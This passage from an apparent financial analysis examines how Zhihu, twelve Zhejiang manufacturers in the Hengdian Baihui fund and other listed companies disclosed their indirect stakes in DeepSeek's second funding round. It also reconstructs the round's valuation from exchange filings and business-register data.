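| 31 August | Zhihu sets up a subsidiary to make the investment | Register |
| 4 September | The subsidiary signs the subscription agreement | Filing |
| 6 September | Zhihu announces the terms | Filing |
| 24 September | Zhihu issues a circular to shareholders | Filing |
| Date unconfirmed | Shareholders vote | Inference |
| 21 October | Zhihu makes another announcement about the fund | Filing |
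| 17 November | The fund joins the platform that holds DeepSeek shares | Register |
| 23 November | Zhihu names DeepSeek | Filing |
| 24 November | Management answers questions on a results call | Press |

The dates of the circular and the October announcement come from 凤凰网's *知乎通过基金间接投资DeepSeek，持股比例为低个位数* (2026), which describes the November filing where Zhihu mentioned both. The subsidiary's date comes from 中金在线's *账上资金42亿，知乎斥15亿间接投资DeepSeek，CEO周源：不会牺牲主业去投资* (2026), a republished article from the newspaper Time Weekly.

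Shareholders almost certainly approved the deal, because the agreement was conditional on their approval and the register now lists Zhihu's subsidiary as a partner in the fund. The date of the meeting and the size of the majority are unconfirmed. The announcement of 21 October may have given the result, since it concerned the same investment and came nearly four weeks after the circular. Even a large majority would be weak evidence of outside shareholders' views, because some Zhihu shares carry more votes than others.

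According to the September filing, Zhihu needed a shareholder vote because the highest of the exchange's size ratios was above 25% and below 100%, which made the commitment a major transaction. Zhihu stated that the fund's manager and general partner were independent of the company and that no shareholder had a material interest that would require them to abstain, so insider involvement was not the reason for the vote.

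### What Zhihu agreed to in September

The fund is Tianjin Lisi Xingshen, the Monolith fund in which Perfect World also invested. Cao Xi, a former partner at Sequoia China, co-founded Monolith and owns 99% of both the fund's manager and its general partner. When Zhihu signed, Cao was the fund's only limited partner, a temporary role until other investors joined. The general partner expected to raise money from about 20 to 30 institutions and companies.

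| Term | What Zhihu announced |
|---|---|
| Commitment | 1.5 billion yuan in cash, from Zhihu's own resources |
| Share of the fund | No more than 30% |
| Life of the fund | Seven years from the first closing, which the general partner can extend by a year at a time, twice |
| Investment period | The first four years |
| Strategy | Mainly early-to-mid-stage unlisted companies in AI and related technology, with ties to mainland China |
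| Paying in | At least three business days' notice of each request for money |
| Management fee | A "mid-single digit" percentage of the money paid in, over the fund's term |
| Profits | Investors recover what they paid in, then receive a "substantial portion" of the rest |
| Reporting | Operating reports twice a year and audited reports once a year |

Because Zhihu's share was limited to 30%, its 1.5 billion yuan implied a fund of at least 5 billion. *豪掷15亿元做LP，知乎要投AI与机器人* (姚, 2026) estimated the fund at about 5 billion by assuming that Zhihu took the full 30%. The fund eventually raised 7.52 billion, according to Perfect World's October filing, and Zhihu's 1.5 billion is 19.95% of that. The register lists the same percentage, as 中金在线 reported, which makes Zhihu the largest limited partner.

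The fund was also large for Monolith. The manager of the firm's yuan-denominated funds had between 5 billion and 10 billion yuan under management at the time of the September announcement, so this fund could have nearly doubled its assets under management.

Zhihu did not publish an exact fee. A fee of 4% to 6% on its 1.5 billion yuan would be 60 to 90 million yuan. This assumes a single charge for the fund's whole life, which is the natural reading because an annual charge of 5% would use up about a third of the money in seven years.

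The fund would have had only about 20 million yuan left to pay such a fee after putting an estimated 7.50 billion into the platform. A fee of 4% to 6% on the whole fund would be 300 million to 450 million yuan. Monolith may have waived the fee, as the terms allow, or may collect it separately or when the fund sells its stake. The estimate of 7.50 billion could also be too high.

The general partner's share of profits is equally vague. Suppose that Zhihu's 1.5 billion yuan doubles to 3 billion, ignoring fees, and that the general partner takes 20% of the gain, which is common in the industry but which Zhihu has not confirmed. Zhihu would first recover its 1.5 billion and then receive 1.2 billion of the gain, for a total of 2.7 billion. The general partner would receive the remaining 300 million. It can also waive its share for particular investors, so two companies in the fund could earn different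 returns on stakes of the same size.

### Did shareholders know they were voting on DeepSeek?

Zhihu described the fund as a blind pool, meaning that investors commit money before the manager has named any investments. Monolith would choose the investments without Zhihu's involvement. The September announcement mentions foundation models (large general-purpose AI systems like DeepSeek's), AI infrastructure, robotics and AI applications, but names no company that the fund might invest in.

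It is unconfirmed whether the circular of 24 September disclosed more. It probably did not name DeepSeek, because Zhihu presented the investment as news two months later. The directors had to tell shareholders before the vote about anything important they learned after the circular, and a plan to put most of the money into DeepSeek would very likely have been important. Perhaps they knew of no such plan, or the 21 October announcement covered it.

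Shareholders who followed the technology press could have guessed that DeepSeek was involved, though other guesses were also reasonable. On 8 September 姚 reported that Monolith had invested in DeepSeek's first round through a different fund, Tianjin Lisi Xingling. The second round was already in the news. But Monolith had also backed Kimi, a Chinese competitor of DeepSeek, and the headline of 姚's article described Zhihu's plan as a bet on AI and robots.

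It is harder to judge how much Zhihu's directors knew. The company had made no large outside investments in 2024 or 2025, according to 中金在线, and then committed about a third of its cash to a fund with no named targets. The subsidiary that signed was four days old. To explain why they chose a fund, the directors said that some AI investments "may be limited" and that well-connected managers could have an advantage in finding them. This would all make sense if Zhihu expected access to a sought-after deal such as DeepSeek's.

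The statement that the targets were undetermined may still have been true. On 6 September the round was still weeks from completion, and Monolith may well have had no agreed allocation. The fund dates from May, before DeepSeek had closed its first round, so Monolith may have created it for a wider purpose.

The difference mattered to shareholders because it changed the risks they faced. Zhihu had described a fund whose manager would choose early-to-mid-stage companies over four years. By 25 November the fund had apparently spent nearly all its money, and its only recorded investment was the platform. DeepSeek, reportedly valued at 615.5 billion yuan, was already one of the most valuable private companies in China. It would have to be worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan for the fund to double its money, and no other holdings would offset a loss.

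Zhihu's wording allowed this. The fund would "primarily" invest in early-to-mid-stage companies, and the published terms include no limit on how much could go into any one of them, so shareholders had no assurance that the fund would diversify.

### What Zhihu added in November

On the evening of 23 November, Zhihu announced that the fund had invested in DeepSeek through an intermediate vehicle. 金融界's *知乎-W(02390.HK)通过基金间接投资DeepSeek* (2026) reproduces most of the announcement. The fund had obtained a "low single-digit" percentage of DeepSeek, and Zhihu held less than 30% of the fund. The board added a short description of DeepSeek's business and repeated, almost word for word, the reasons it had given in September for joining the fund.

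Zhihu did not disclose how much the fund had paid, when it had paid or at what valuation. The announcement also omitted Zhihu's look-through stake and the amount Zhihu had invested, as TechNode pointed out in *Zhihu discloses indirect investment in DeepSeek through fund* (2026). Readers who knew to look could find the commitment of 1.5 billion yuan in the September filing.

The two percentages were much vaguer than necessary. If "low single-digit" means 1% to 3%, and Zhihu held less than 30% of the fund, its look-through stake in DeepSeek could be anything below 0.9%. Based on the register, the stake is about 0.25%. Zhihu certainly knew its share of the fund more precisely than "below 30%", a limit it had given before anyone else joined the fund. Korrun, which invested far less, had published its look-through stake to four decimal places in July.

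Much of the news was already public. The press had reported the platform's new partners four days earlier, and anyone who recognised Tianjin Lisi Xingshen from Zhihu's September filing could link Zhihu to the platform. But a casual reader cannot learn every company behind a fund from its register entry, and Zhihu's announcement put the link in an official document. The announcement also came the day before Zhihu's third-quarter results, which gave investors a chance to ask about it.

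### Could Zhihu afford it?

Several people asked about the investment on Zhihu's results call of 24 November. Zhou Yuan, the company's founder, chairman and chief executive, called it a long-term strategic decision that followed thorough research and careful assessment. Zhou said the company had a very clear view of the investment's strategic purpose, funding and long-term value, and had allowed for its cash reserves and future needs. Zhou added that Zhihu would not sacrifice its main business, its financial stability or shareholders' long-term interests for a strategic investment.

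Zhou's answer leaves unclear whether Zhihu had researched DeepSeek or the fund and its manager. If it was DeepSeek, Zhihu had assessed the target before committing its money or before the fund invested, which is hard to reconcile with a blind pool in which it had no say. If it was the fund and its manager, the research is little evidence of whether DeepSeek was a good investment at this price. Time Weekly also telephoned the fund to ask about Zhihu's investment, but the person who answered declined to comment.

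The figures support management's position that Zhihu can afford the investment. Zhihu had 4.24 billion yuan in cash, deposits and short-term investments at the end of September, according to 中金在线. That was six days after the circular, so the vote had probably not yet taken place and the total probably still included the 1.5 billion. Paying it would leave about 2.74 billion. Zhihu's adjusted loss for the quarter, which excludes some costs, was 30.8 million yuan on revenue of 659 million. The remaining money would cover losses of that size for more than twenty years.

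Critics therefore focused more on risk and priorities than on solvency. 吴 (2026), in *知乎拟斥资15亿元参设AI领域基金，上半年业绩承压*, discussed the plan alongside Zhihu's weak first half, when revenue fell 7.2% to 1.342 billion yuan and the company made a net loss of 45.9 million yuan. Insider Monkey asked in the headline of *Zhihu (ZH) Signed a Conditional RMB1.5 Billion AI Fund Deal* whether the deal could justify the risk. Both articles appeared before outsiders could be sure where the money would go.

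The commitment was more than half of Zhihu's 2025 revenue of 2.749 billion yuan and about forty times its adjusted profit for that year. That profit, 37.9 million yuan, was its first in five years.

The fund commitment was also large compared with Zhihu's market value. According to its share-repurchase filing of 6 October, Zhihu, which is also listed in New York, bought back American shares the day before at about $3.43 each. Each American share represents three ordinary shares, and the percentages in the filing imply a total of about 259 million ordinary shares. At that price, Zhihu was worth about $296 million, or 2 billion yuan at the exchange rate implied by the reported size of DeepSeek's round. The commitment was about three quarters of this, which fits the 25% to 100% range Zhihu had announced.

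By the same calculation, the market valued Zhihu at less than half its cash and short-term investments, before deducting what it owed. Shareholders in a company like that could ask for the money back instead of a stake in DeepSeek. Zhou promised on the call that share buybacks would continue, and on 5 October the company spent about $234,000 on them. At that daily rate, it would take nearly four years to spend as much on buybacks as the 1.5 billion yuan it committed to the fund.

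Part of the case for the investment is what Zhihu might learn or earn from being close to AI developers. In September the directors mentioned possible cooperation in Zhihu's AI search product, its content business and its "expert data solutions", which supply specialist knowledge to AI companies. *知乎CEO回应间接投资DeepSeek* (杨, 2026) reports that Zhou again spoke of long-term cooperation with the industry in November. Wang Han, the finance chief, said expert data was a very suitable way for Zhihu to take part in the AI boom.

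Zhihu has not announced any such cooperation with DeepSeek and told shareholders that it would judge any business arrangement separately. It could also sell data to AI companies without owning part of one. The strategic benefit of its 1.5 billion yuan commitment is therefore uncertain.

Zhihu has one encouraging precedent for its DeepSeek investment. In April 2023 it led an early investment of tens of millions of yuan in ModelBest, which develops AI models that run on phones and other devices. Li Dahai, then Zhihu's chief technology officer, became ModelBest's chief executive two months later and is still a non-executive director of Zhihu. ModelBest is now worth over a billion dollars and has begun preparing for a mainland listing, according to 姚. But Zhihu chose ModelBest itself and invested directly at the start, whereas it invested in DeepSeek late, at a very high valuation, through a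 fund that another firm controls.

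## What did the manufacturers behind the Hengdian fund disclose?

Twelve listed companies hold small stakes in DeepSeek through a fund called Hengdian Baihui. Eleven of them come from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, and most manufacture goods such as suits, socks and range hoods. In September and October they announced that they were investing in a fund for high-growth technology companies. None of the twelve is known to have named DeepSeek in a filing. The connection became official in November, when the business register listed the fund as a partner in the platform, with a 1.43% share.

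### Who put in the money

Hengdian is a Zhejiang conglomerate that controls six listed companies. Its wholly owned investment firm, Hengdian Capital, manages the fund, which was set up on 8 June 2026. On 23 September, five days after the fund registered with the industry association, investors began signing an agreement to enlarge it to 1.65 billion yuan.

*DeepSeek融资中最低调的一笔钱* (高见Pro, 2026), a commentary published by 钛媒体, lists the amount each partner committed. The companies' own filings support every amount below except Dazhong Transportation's. The last column is an estimate of each company's indirect stake in DeepSeek, calculated by multiplying its share of the fund by the fund's 1.43% stake in the platform and the platform's 17.265% stake in DeepSeek.

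| Listed company | Business | Commitment (million yuan) | Share of the fund | Look-through stake in DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfar Zhilian | Logistics and chemicals | 330 | 20.00% | 0.049% |
| Xin'an Chemical | Silicones | 220 | 13.33% | 0.033% |
| Youngor | Menswear | 220 | 13.33% | 0.033% |
| Hengdian Group DMEGC | Magnets and solar panels | 165 | 10.00% | 0.025% |
| Robam | Kitchen appliances | 110 | 6.67% | 0.016% |
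| Jasan Group | Socks and other knitwear | 66 | 4.00% | 0.0099% |
| Nanhua Futures, through Nanhua Capital | Futures broking | 55 | 3.33% | 0.0082% |
| Innuovo | Magnets and motors | 55 | 3.33% | 0.0082% |
| Tospo Lighting | Lighting | 55 | 3.33% | 0.0082% |
| Dazhong Transportation | Taxis, in Shanghai | 55 | 3.33% | 0.0082% |
| Zhejiang Digital Culture | Digital media | 44 | 2.67% | 0.0066% |
| Tongxing Technology | Refrigeration parts | 11 | 0.67% | 0.0016% |
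| **Total** | | **1,386** | **84.00%** | **0.21%** |

The other 264 million yuan came from Hengdian's parent company; Hengdian Capital; Sanheng, a related investment company; and Xu Wencai, a senior vice-president of the group, who personally committed 44 million.

The sizes of the commitments suggest that Hengdian Capital planned the fund in round numbers and then raised each by 10%. Each commitment is a multiple of 11 million yuan if the manager's 1.65 million is added to its parent's 163.35 million. Dividing by 1.1 gives 300 million for Transfar Zhilian, 200 million for Youngor, 10 million for Tongxing and 1.5 billion for the whole fund.

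At the rate implied by Tencent's reported payment, 1.5 billion yuan would also buy 1.43% of the platform, and 高见Pro gives the same figure for the fund's allocation. Hengdian Capital therefore seems to have planned a single purchase of 1.5 billion yuan and asked each investor for a tenth more, probably to cover fees and costs. If so, the firm already had a deal of that size in mind when the investors signed in September. Whether the investors knew that the deal involved DeepSeek is not clear from the arithmetic.

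### What the companies told shareholders in September and October

Zhejiang Digital Culture said in its September filing that the fund would invest in "high-tech fields with high growth potential", and that the company hoped to find new technology to use in its own business. The filing does not mention DeepSeek or artificial intelligence. It names only the manager and Zhejiang Digital Culture, and groups the other investors as "other limited partners" because Hengdian Capital was still recruiting them.

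The other companies described the fund similarly. DMEGC expected it to back companies with strong innovation and growth potential, according to 智通财经's *横店东磁(002056.SZ)拟不超1.65亿元认购横店柏晖基金份额* (2026). Tospo was interested in new applications among its suppliers and customers, according to 格隆汇's *得邦照明(603303.SH)：以不超过5500万元参与认购横店柏晖的基金份额* (2026).

Jasan, which makes socks, and Robam, which makes range hoods, gave almost identical reasons for investing. Jasan wanted to use a professional institution's skills and resources, broaden its investment channels and raise the company's overall value, according to 格隆汇's *健盛集团(603558.SH)：以不超过6600万元参与认购横店柏晖的基金份额* (2026). Five days later, Robam used nearly the same sentence in an announcement that 财经网's *老板电器:拟参与认购私募基金份额* (2026) reproduces. Perhaps Hengdian Capital supplied the wording, or both companies used standard phrases. Neither company told shareholders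 much about why it wanted this particular fund.

The published terms also resemble those of a general technology fund. The fund runs for 12 years, with eight for investing and four for selling, and the manager can extend it twice, by a year each time. Hengdian Capital appoints all three members of the investment committee, who must all agree to every purchase. The fund may invest through other partnerships, and it holds its DeepSeek stake this way, through the platform.

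On 19 October, Transfar Zhilian and Tongxing both updated their filings to say that the enlarged fund had completed its registration, but neither mentioned an investment. Youngor announced its 220 million yuan investment the same evening.

On 22 October, the reporters 吴嘉敏 and 黎倩 (2026) examined the fund closely in *浙江民营资本组团押注科创*. They listed its main investors and asked why they were buying into technology, but did not mention DeepSeek. Two weeks later, 高见Pro named the fund as a DeepSeek investor, and the register confirmed it on 19 November.

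The companies' description of the fund was accurate, since DeepSeek is a fast-growing technology company, but it left out important information. If the fund paid 1.5 billion yuan for its share of the platform, about 91% of its commitments went into one company. Shareholders who read about a 12-year technology fund could reasonably have expected it to invest in a range of companies, as Zhihu's shareholders could with the Monolith fund.

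A broad purpose may have a legal advantage. When a company applies to list in China, regulators check how many shareholders it really has. 高见Pro, citing unnamed specialists, reports that regulators count every investor behind a fund created to buy that one company, but usually count a registered fund with wider aims as a single shareholder. Hengdian Baihui's stated purpose could put it in the second group. Regulators could still treat it as a single-company fund because nine-tenths of its money is in DeepSeek.

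### Only Transfar Zhilian is known to have named DeepSeek

After the register changed, National Business Daily asked several of the companies why they had invested. 叶 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿元融资落地背后*, reports three replies:

- **Transfar Zhilian** described investing in DeepSeek as a combination of "industrial synergy and financial investment". It argued that its logistics business and automated chemical plants offered Chinese AI models plenty of practical uses.
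- **Robam** linked the investment to its strategy of "AI cooking", then repeated the reasons from its September filing.
- **Youngor** replied that it was "actively exploring investment directions in emerging fields".

Only Transfar Zhilian's reply mentions DeepSeek, and the newspaper paraphrases that part. The reply is good evidence that the company knew by 19 November what the fund had bought, but a comment to a reporter, unlike an exchange filing, does not reach all shareholders at once.

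Some investors in DeepSeek's first round had disclosed much more. Like Korrun, the supplement maker By-Health gave its look-through stake in a July filing. It had invested 130 million yuan for 0.04% through a fund run by Monolith, according to 虎嗅网's *汤臣倍健，悄悄投了AI半壁江山* (2026). Transfar Zhilian has a similar percentage and committed two and a half times as much, but it gave no comparable figure in its October filings.

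The companies may have thought DeepSeek was too small a part of their business to mention, or the fund's agreement may have restricted what they could disclose. Zhejiang Digital Culture had promised to announce significant progress in stages, and Transfar Zhilian had promised to follow developments and disclose them as the rules require. It is unconfirmed whether any of the twelve companies has filed an update since the register changed.

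Tongxing announced its investment of 11 million yuan even though the amount did not require board approval. This supports the view that Shenzhen's rule on investing alongside professional managers applies whatever the amount.

### Why would a clothing company want this?

Youngor's 220 million yuan investment in a technology fund is a fairly ordinary use of spare cash for the company. It has invested outside clothing since the 1990s, and Chinese media call it the "Buffett of the clothing industry". According to 吴嘉敏 and 黎倩, investments produced 1.815 billion of its 2.123 billion yuan in net profit in the first half of 2026.

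The fund is a bigger commitment for Transfar Zhilian, whose 330 million yuan is more than half its 2025 net profit of 590 million. Much of that profit came from an investment gain of 445 million. An industry source told 吴嘉敏 and 黎倩 that companies were moving idle money into technology because shares, futures and property had disappointed them.

DeepSeek reportedly asked every backer what data and business cooperation it could offer, so it had its own reasons to accept industrial investors. 高见Pro adds that DeepSeek wanted investors with listed-company backgrounds and at least 100 million yuan from each limited partner, and argues that Hengdian met every condition. But the partner list shows that nine of the fund's 15 limited partners committed less than 100 million yuan, so Hengdian would not have met the minimum if it applied to investors inside a fund. DeepSeek may have applied the minimum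 only to the fund as a whole, or made an exception.

Local connections are another possible explanation. In *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局*, 韦 (2026) describes the Zhejiang investors as a gathering of Liang's neighbours. Liang comes from Guangdong but studied at Zhejiang University, where Xu Wencai was once deputy head of the business administration department. This does not show that the two knew each other, and 韦 acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell how much old friendships mattered.

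韦 also estimates that investors linked to Zhejiang account for about 3.55 billion yuan over both rounds, or roughly 2.3% of the money raised. The figure combines commitments to funds with sums invested in DeepSeek, so 韦 treats it as only a rough guide.

### Places in the fund changed hands for nothing

Transfar Zhilian originally committed 550 million yuan, a third of the fund. On 8 October it agreed to transfer 220 million yuan of that commitment to Xin'an Chemical, another listed company in the Transfar group, at a price of zero. 格隆汇's *传化智联(002010.SZ)：拟转让部分私募基金认购份额* (2026) describes the transfer from the seller's side, and 智通财经's *新安股份(600596.SH)拟受让横店柏晖基金份额* (2026) describes it from the buyer's. Innuovo had already arranged to take over a 55 million yuan commitment from a Hengdian company on the same terms, according to its September filing.

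A price of zero is normal when the seller has not yet paid anything into the fund, because the seller has no cost to recover and the buyer takes over the duty to pay. But a place in a fund can be valuable if the fund has access to a deal that many people want. 高见Pro reports that some managers raised money to invest in DeepSeek, failed to get an allocation and had to return the money.

If Transfar Zhilian knew that the fund had such an allocation, it gave its sister company Xin'an 40% of a valuable opportunity for free, which benefited Xin'an's outside shareholders at the expense of its own. If the fund's purchase was still uncertain, zero was a fair price. Readers cannot tell which was the case from the October filings, which omit what the fund planned to buy. Innuovo's shareholders had less to worry about because their company was receiving the place.

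The insiders' involvement led to more formal checks. Transfar Zhilian's board approved the transfer as a related-party transaction. At Innuovo, Xu and three other directors with Hengdian connections abstained from the board's vote. Conflicted directors also abstained at Nanhua Futures, where Xu is a non-executive director, according to 观点网's *南华期货附属拟出资不超人民币5500万元认购横店柏晖基金份额* (2026). Robam, which has no such ties to Hengdian, needed only its general manager's approval for 110 million yuan.

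### Other funds that may lead to DeepSeek

The register firmly links the funds behind Perfect World, Zijin Mining, Runze and Lens Technology to the platform. The Securities Times identified Century Huatong's fund as another way of investing in the round.

The evidence is much weaker for a group of companies that announced fund investments in mid-October, just before the round reportedly closed. 金融界's *出资12亿，“钼爷”于泳也要投DeepSeek?* (2026) noticed that the managers of all three funds involved had already backed DeepSeek:

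| Listed company | Business | Commitment (million yuan) | Fund manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMOC | Mining | 500 | CPE |
| CMOC | Mining | 400 | IDG Capital |
| Dahua | Security cameras | 500 | Loyal Valley |
| Proya | Cosmetics | 100 | Loyal Valley |
| Xinpeng Industry | Car and telecoms parts | 100 | Loyal Valley |
| LBX Pharmacy | Pharmacies | 50 | Loyal Valley |
| Zigong Conveying Machinery | Conveyors | 30 | Loyal Valley |

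A joint venture involving a subsidiary of Hendi Pharmaceutical committed another 100 million yuan to the Loyal Valley fund. CMOC's largest shareholder, Hongshang, is also an investor, with 300 million yuan. By mid-October the fund had named 11 limited partners with commitments of 1.7 billion yuan, less than half its target of 3.6 billion.

Loyal Valley put about 1.5 billion yuan into DeepSeek's first round, and its new fund's first stated target is the development of large AI models. A second investment in DeepSeek is therefore plausible, but Loyal Valley could equally have wanted the money for DeepSeek's competitors. CMOC's commitment to an IDG fund is slightly more likely to have gone into the second round, because 高见Pro lists IDG among that round's investors. However, IDG runs more than one fund, and it is unconfirmed whether this one holds a stake in DeepSeek.

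In these cases, a fund's stated purpose is a poor guide to whether it is connected with the second round. Loyal Valley's investors announced a fund for large AI models, but its connection with the round is still a guess. Zhejiang Digital Culture's filing on Hengdian Baihui did not mention AI, but the public register lists that fund's share of the platform.

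## Can the price of the round be worked out from the filings?

The filings and the business register together suggest that DeepSeek was worth at most about 607 billion yuan after the second round. Press reports of what investors paid narrow this to about 605.5 billion. The Information reported a post-money valuation of 615.5 billion, which is 10 billion higher and does not quite fit the other evidence.

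Dividing the sum an investor paid by the percentage of the company it received gives the post-money valuation. For the first round, Korrun disclosed both numbers in one filing. No investor is known to have done so for the second round, so the percentages have to come from the register and the sums from fund announcements or the press.

### How three July filings gave away the first-round price

Three mainland-listed companies disclosed indirect stakes in DeepSeek on 16 July 2026, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股*. Korrun and By-Health both invested through Lisi Xingling, the fund that Monolith used for the first round. Andon Health, which makes medical devices, invested 750 million yuan through a Hong Kong subsidiary and a fund run by Shixiang.

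Korrun's filing is the most useful because it covered the fund as well as Korrun's own stake. By 15 July, Lisi Xingling had put all 2.9 billion yuan of its paid-in money into the first-round platform, which gave it 0.8265% of DeepSeek, as 证券时报 reported. The price follows directly:

2.9 billion ÷ 0.8265% = 350.9 billion yuan

The other two companies' figures seem inconsistent. By-Health's 130 million yuan for 0.04% implies a valuation of 325 billion yuan, while Andon Health's 750 million for about 0.21% implies 357 billion. Yicai's *DeepSeek真实估值浮出水面？* (2026) gave a range of 325 billion to 350.9 billion, excluding Andon Health. It attributed the spread to rounded percentages and differences in the intermediate vehicles' accounting.

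Rounding alone can explain it. A stake published as 0.04% could be anything from 0.035% to 0.045%, and the two ends of that range give very different valuations. The last column below shows the valuations that each published percentage allows.

| Investor | Amount (million yuan) | Published stake | Implied valuation (billion yuan) | Range allowed by rounding (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
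| Lisi Xingling, the fund | 2,900 | 0.8265% | 350.9 | 350.86 to 350.90 |
| Korrun | 40 | 0.0114% | 350.9 | 349.3 to 352.4 |
| Andon Health | 750 | 0.21% | 357.1 | 348.8 to 365.9 |
| By-Health | 130 | 0.04% | 325.0 | 288.9 to 371.4 |

All four ranges include 350.9 billion yuan. By-Health's figure is lower because of rounding. By-Health supplied 130 million of the fund's 2.9 billion yuan, which gave it an indirect stake of about 0.037% in DeepSeek. Rounding that to 0.04% makes the stake look 8% bigger and the implied valuation correspondingly lower. A different intermediary cannot explain the lower figure, because By-Health and Korrun invested through the same fund.

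Andon Health's figure also fits a valuation of 350.9 billion yuan, at which 750 million yuan buys 0.214%, which rounds to the published 0.21%. The rounded percentage would be the same if the Shixiang fund had kept up to about 30 million yuan of Andon Health's money for costs, so the percentage doesn't show whether the fund did.

The register supports Korrun's figures. *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) found that Lisi Xingling held 9.70% of the first-round platform, which then held 8.52% of DeepSeek. Multiplying the two gives an indirect stake of 0.826%. The state AI fund invested directly, so its stake provides a check independent of Monolith. It reportedly paid about 980 million yuan for 0.28%, which implies a valuation of 350 billion yuan.

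### Why some reports put the first round near 400 billion

凤凰网科技's *消息称DeepSeek二轮融资增至1000亿元，投前估值约5000亿元* (2026) cites unnamed earlier reports for a first-round post-money valuation of close to 400 billion yuan. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) gives a possible derivation of that number. In this account, DeepSeek was worth about 350 billion yuan before the new money. It then created an employee share option pool equal to 5% of the company, which added about 17.5 billion and brought the value to 367.5 billion. The investors' cash took it close to 400 billion.

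The register does not fit this account. The platform and the state AI fund together received 8.80% of DeepSeek, and the contributions reported for their investors add up to about 31 billion yuan. That stake would have cost 35 billion at a valuation of 400 billion yuan, but 30.9 billion at 350.9 billion, which matches the reported contributions. The 350 billion valuation therefore probably already included the new money, and some reports seem to have added it a second time.

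Counting the options is legitimate, because employees who exercise them will own shares not yet on the register. Including them would raise the first-round valuation to about 368 billion yuan, still well short of 400 billion.

The first round also shows how the division can go wrong. Dividing its reported size of 51 billion yuan by 8.80% gives 580 billion, which is far too high because the total includes 20 billion from Liang, who received none of the new shares registered in July. 叶 reports that Liang's direct stake fell from 34% to 31.01% and that the largest shareholder, Ningbo Cheng'en, went from 66% to 60.19%. Both stakes fell by the same proportion, as they would if neither holder had bought new shares. What Liang received for the 20 billion is unconfirmed.

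### From Zhihu's filings to a price

The price cannot be worked out from Zhihu's November announcement alone, because it gave only a "low single-digit" percentage and no amount. Even with the fund known to have raised about 7.5 billion yuan, the range is wide. DeepSeek would be worth about 750 billion yuan if the percentage was 1%, and about 250 billion if it was 3%.

Zhihu's September filing and the register supply what is missing:

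1. Zhihu's 1.5 billion yuan is 19.95% of the fund, Lisi Xingshen, so the whole fund is 7.52 billion yuan, the size that Perfect World also announced.
2. The fund holds 7.1740% of the platform, which holds 17.2650% of DeepSeek. Multiplying these gives the fund 1.2386% of DeepSeek, which is indeed a low single-digit percentage.
3. If the fund spent all its money on this stake, DeepSeek was worth 7.52 billion ÷ 1.2386%, or 607 billion yuan.

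The platform's 17.2650% stake is slightly less than the 17.43% that all the new shares represent. The state AI fund took the remaining 32,237 yuan of new registered capital, as register data in 中华网's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) confirms.

Zhihu's indirect stake in DeepSeek is 0.247%, which is 19.95% of the fund's 1.2386%. Zhihu committed twice as much money as Andon Health for a stake slightly larger than the 0.214% that Andon Health's money could buy in the first round.

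The percentages in this calculation are precise to four decimal places, so rounding hardly matters. The uncertainty is in how much the fund spent. A fund normally cannot spend more than it has raised, but it can easily spend less, because it may keep some money for fees or leave some uninvested. The 607 billion is therefore an upper limit, provided the fund did not borrow and nobody paid its costs or part of the price separately.

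If Monolith took its fee, estimated at 4% to 6%, out of the whole fund before investing, the price would fall to between 571 billion and 583 billion yuan. From the filings and the register alone, a reader could therefore estimate DeepSeek's value at between about 570 billion and 607 billion yuan, assuming the fund spent the rest of its money on DeepSeek.

Two details favour the top of that range. Lisi Xingling, Monolith's first-round fund, put all its paid-in money into DeepSeek, so Monolith has at least once not taken fees out of the money it invests. Zhihu's terms require the fund to return unused contributions to its investors, so Monolith had little reason to raise much more than it needed.

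### Why the Hengdian fund gives a higher figure

The same calculation works for any fund whose size and share of the platform are both known. 动察Beating reports that a second Perfect World filing, from 22 October, gave the size of Shixiang's new fund, Shixiang Shangshi, as 3.65 billion yuan. The platform percentages in the table come from the register, as 杨 reported them.

| Fund | Money raised or committed (billion yuan) | Share of the platform | Look-through stake in DeepSeek | Implied valuation (billion yuan) |
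|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisi Xingshen (Monolith) | 7.52 | 7.1740% | 1.239% | 607 |
| Shixiang Shangshi | 3.65 | 3.3479% | 0.578% | 631 |
| Xiamen Shidai Shenyuan (CATL) | about 4.9 | 4.4410% | 0.767% | 639 |
| Hengdian Baihui | 1.65 | 1.4348% | 0.248% | 666 |

These funds may all have paid the same price. They bought into the same platform, and the implied valuations are higher where a fund raised more than it needed. Hengdian Baihui seems to have raised exactly 10% more than its planned purchase. Using the planned 1.5 billion yuan instead of the 1.65 billion committed reduces its implied valuation from 666 billion to 605.5 billion.

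Shixiang's fund would have about 150 million yuan left at that valuation, or 4% of what it raised, which is a plausible amount for fees. The CATL fund would have about 5% left for fees or its other targets.

Each figure is an upper limit on the price, so averaging them would be a mistake. The average is 636 billion yuan, which is more than the Monolith fund could have paid. If all the investors bought at the same price, the lowest limit applies to all of them. The other three are consistent with that limit but don't lower it.

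The assumption that all investors paid the same price is unproven. However, the reported payments by Tencent, Monolith and Boyu match their shares of the platform, so none of them is likely to have received a large discount.

### Does 615.5 billion fit the register?

The capital increase provides an estimate for the round as a whole. New investors received 3,471,211 yuan of DeepSeek's 19,918,707 yuan of registered capital, or 17.43%. Unlike in the first round, nearly all the reported money can be matched to buyers of these shares, so the division is safe:

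105.5 billion ÷ 17.43% = about 605.4 billion yuan

Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for a look-through stake of 1.651%, which implies a valuation of 605.5 billion yuan. The state AI fund's 0.162% stake from this round implies the same valuation if the fund paid 980 million yuan. These three estimates use press figures for the amounts paid, most of which come from The Information, so they are not fully independent of one another. They are consistent with the ceiling derived from Zhihu's and Perfect World's filings, which does not rely on press figures.

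They also agree with reports of DeepSeek's pre-money valuation. *报道：DeepSeek重启融资，投前估值5000亿元*, published by Caijing (财经) in August, put it at about 500 billion, citing several people involved in the deal. Bloomberg reported the same figure on 22 October, according to 动察Beating. Adding the 105.5 billion raised gives 605.5 billion.

The reported 615.5 billion is exactly 10 billion more than this figure. At that valuation, 17.43% of DeepSeek would have cost 107.3 billion yuan, almost 2 billion more than the reported size of the round. The Monolith fund would have owed 7.62 billion, about 100 million more than it had raised. Fees cannot explain the difference, because money kept back for fees would put the true price below the 607 billion ceiling.

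Several explanations are possible:

- **A wrong digit.** Someone may have written 615.5 for 605.5. This would explain the difference exactly.
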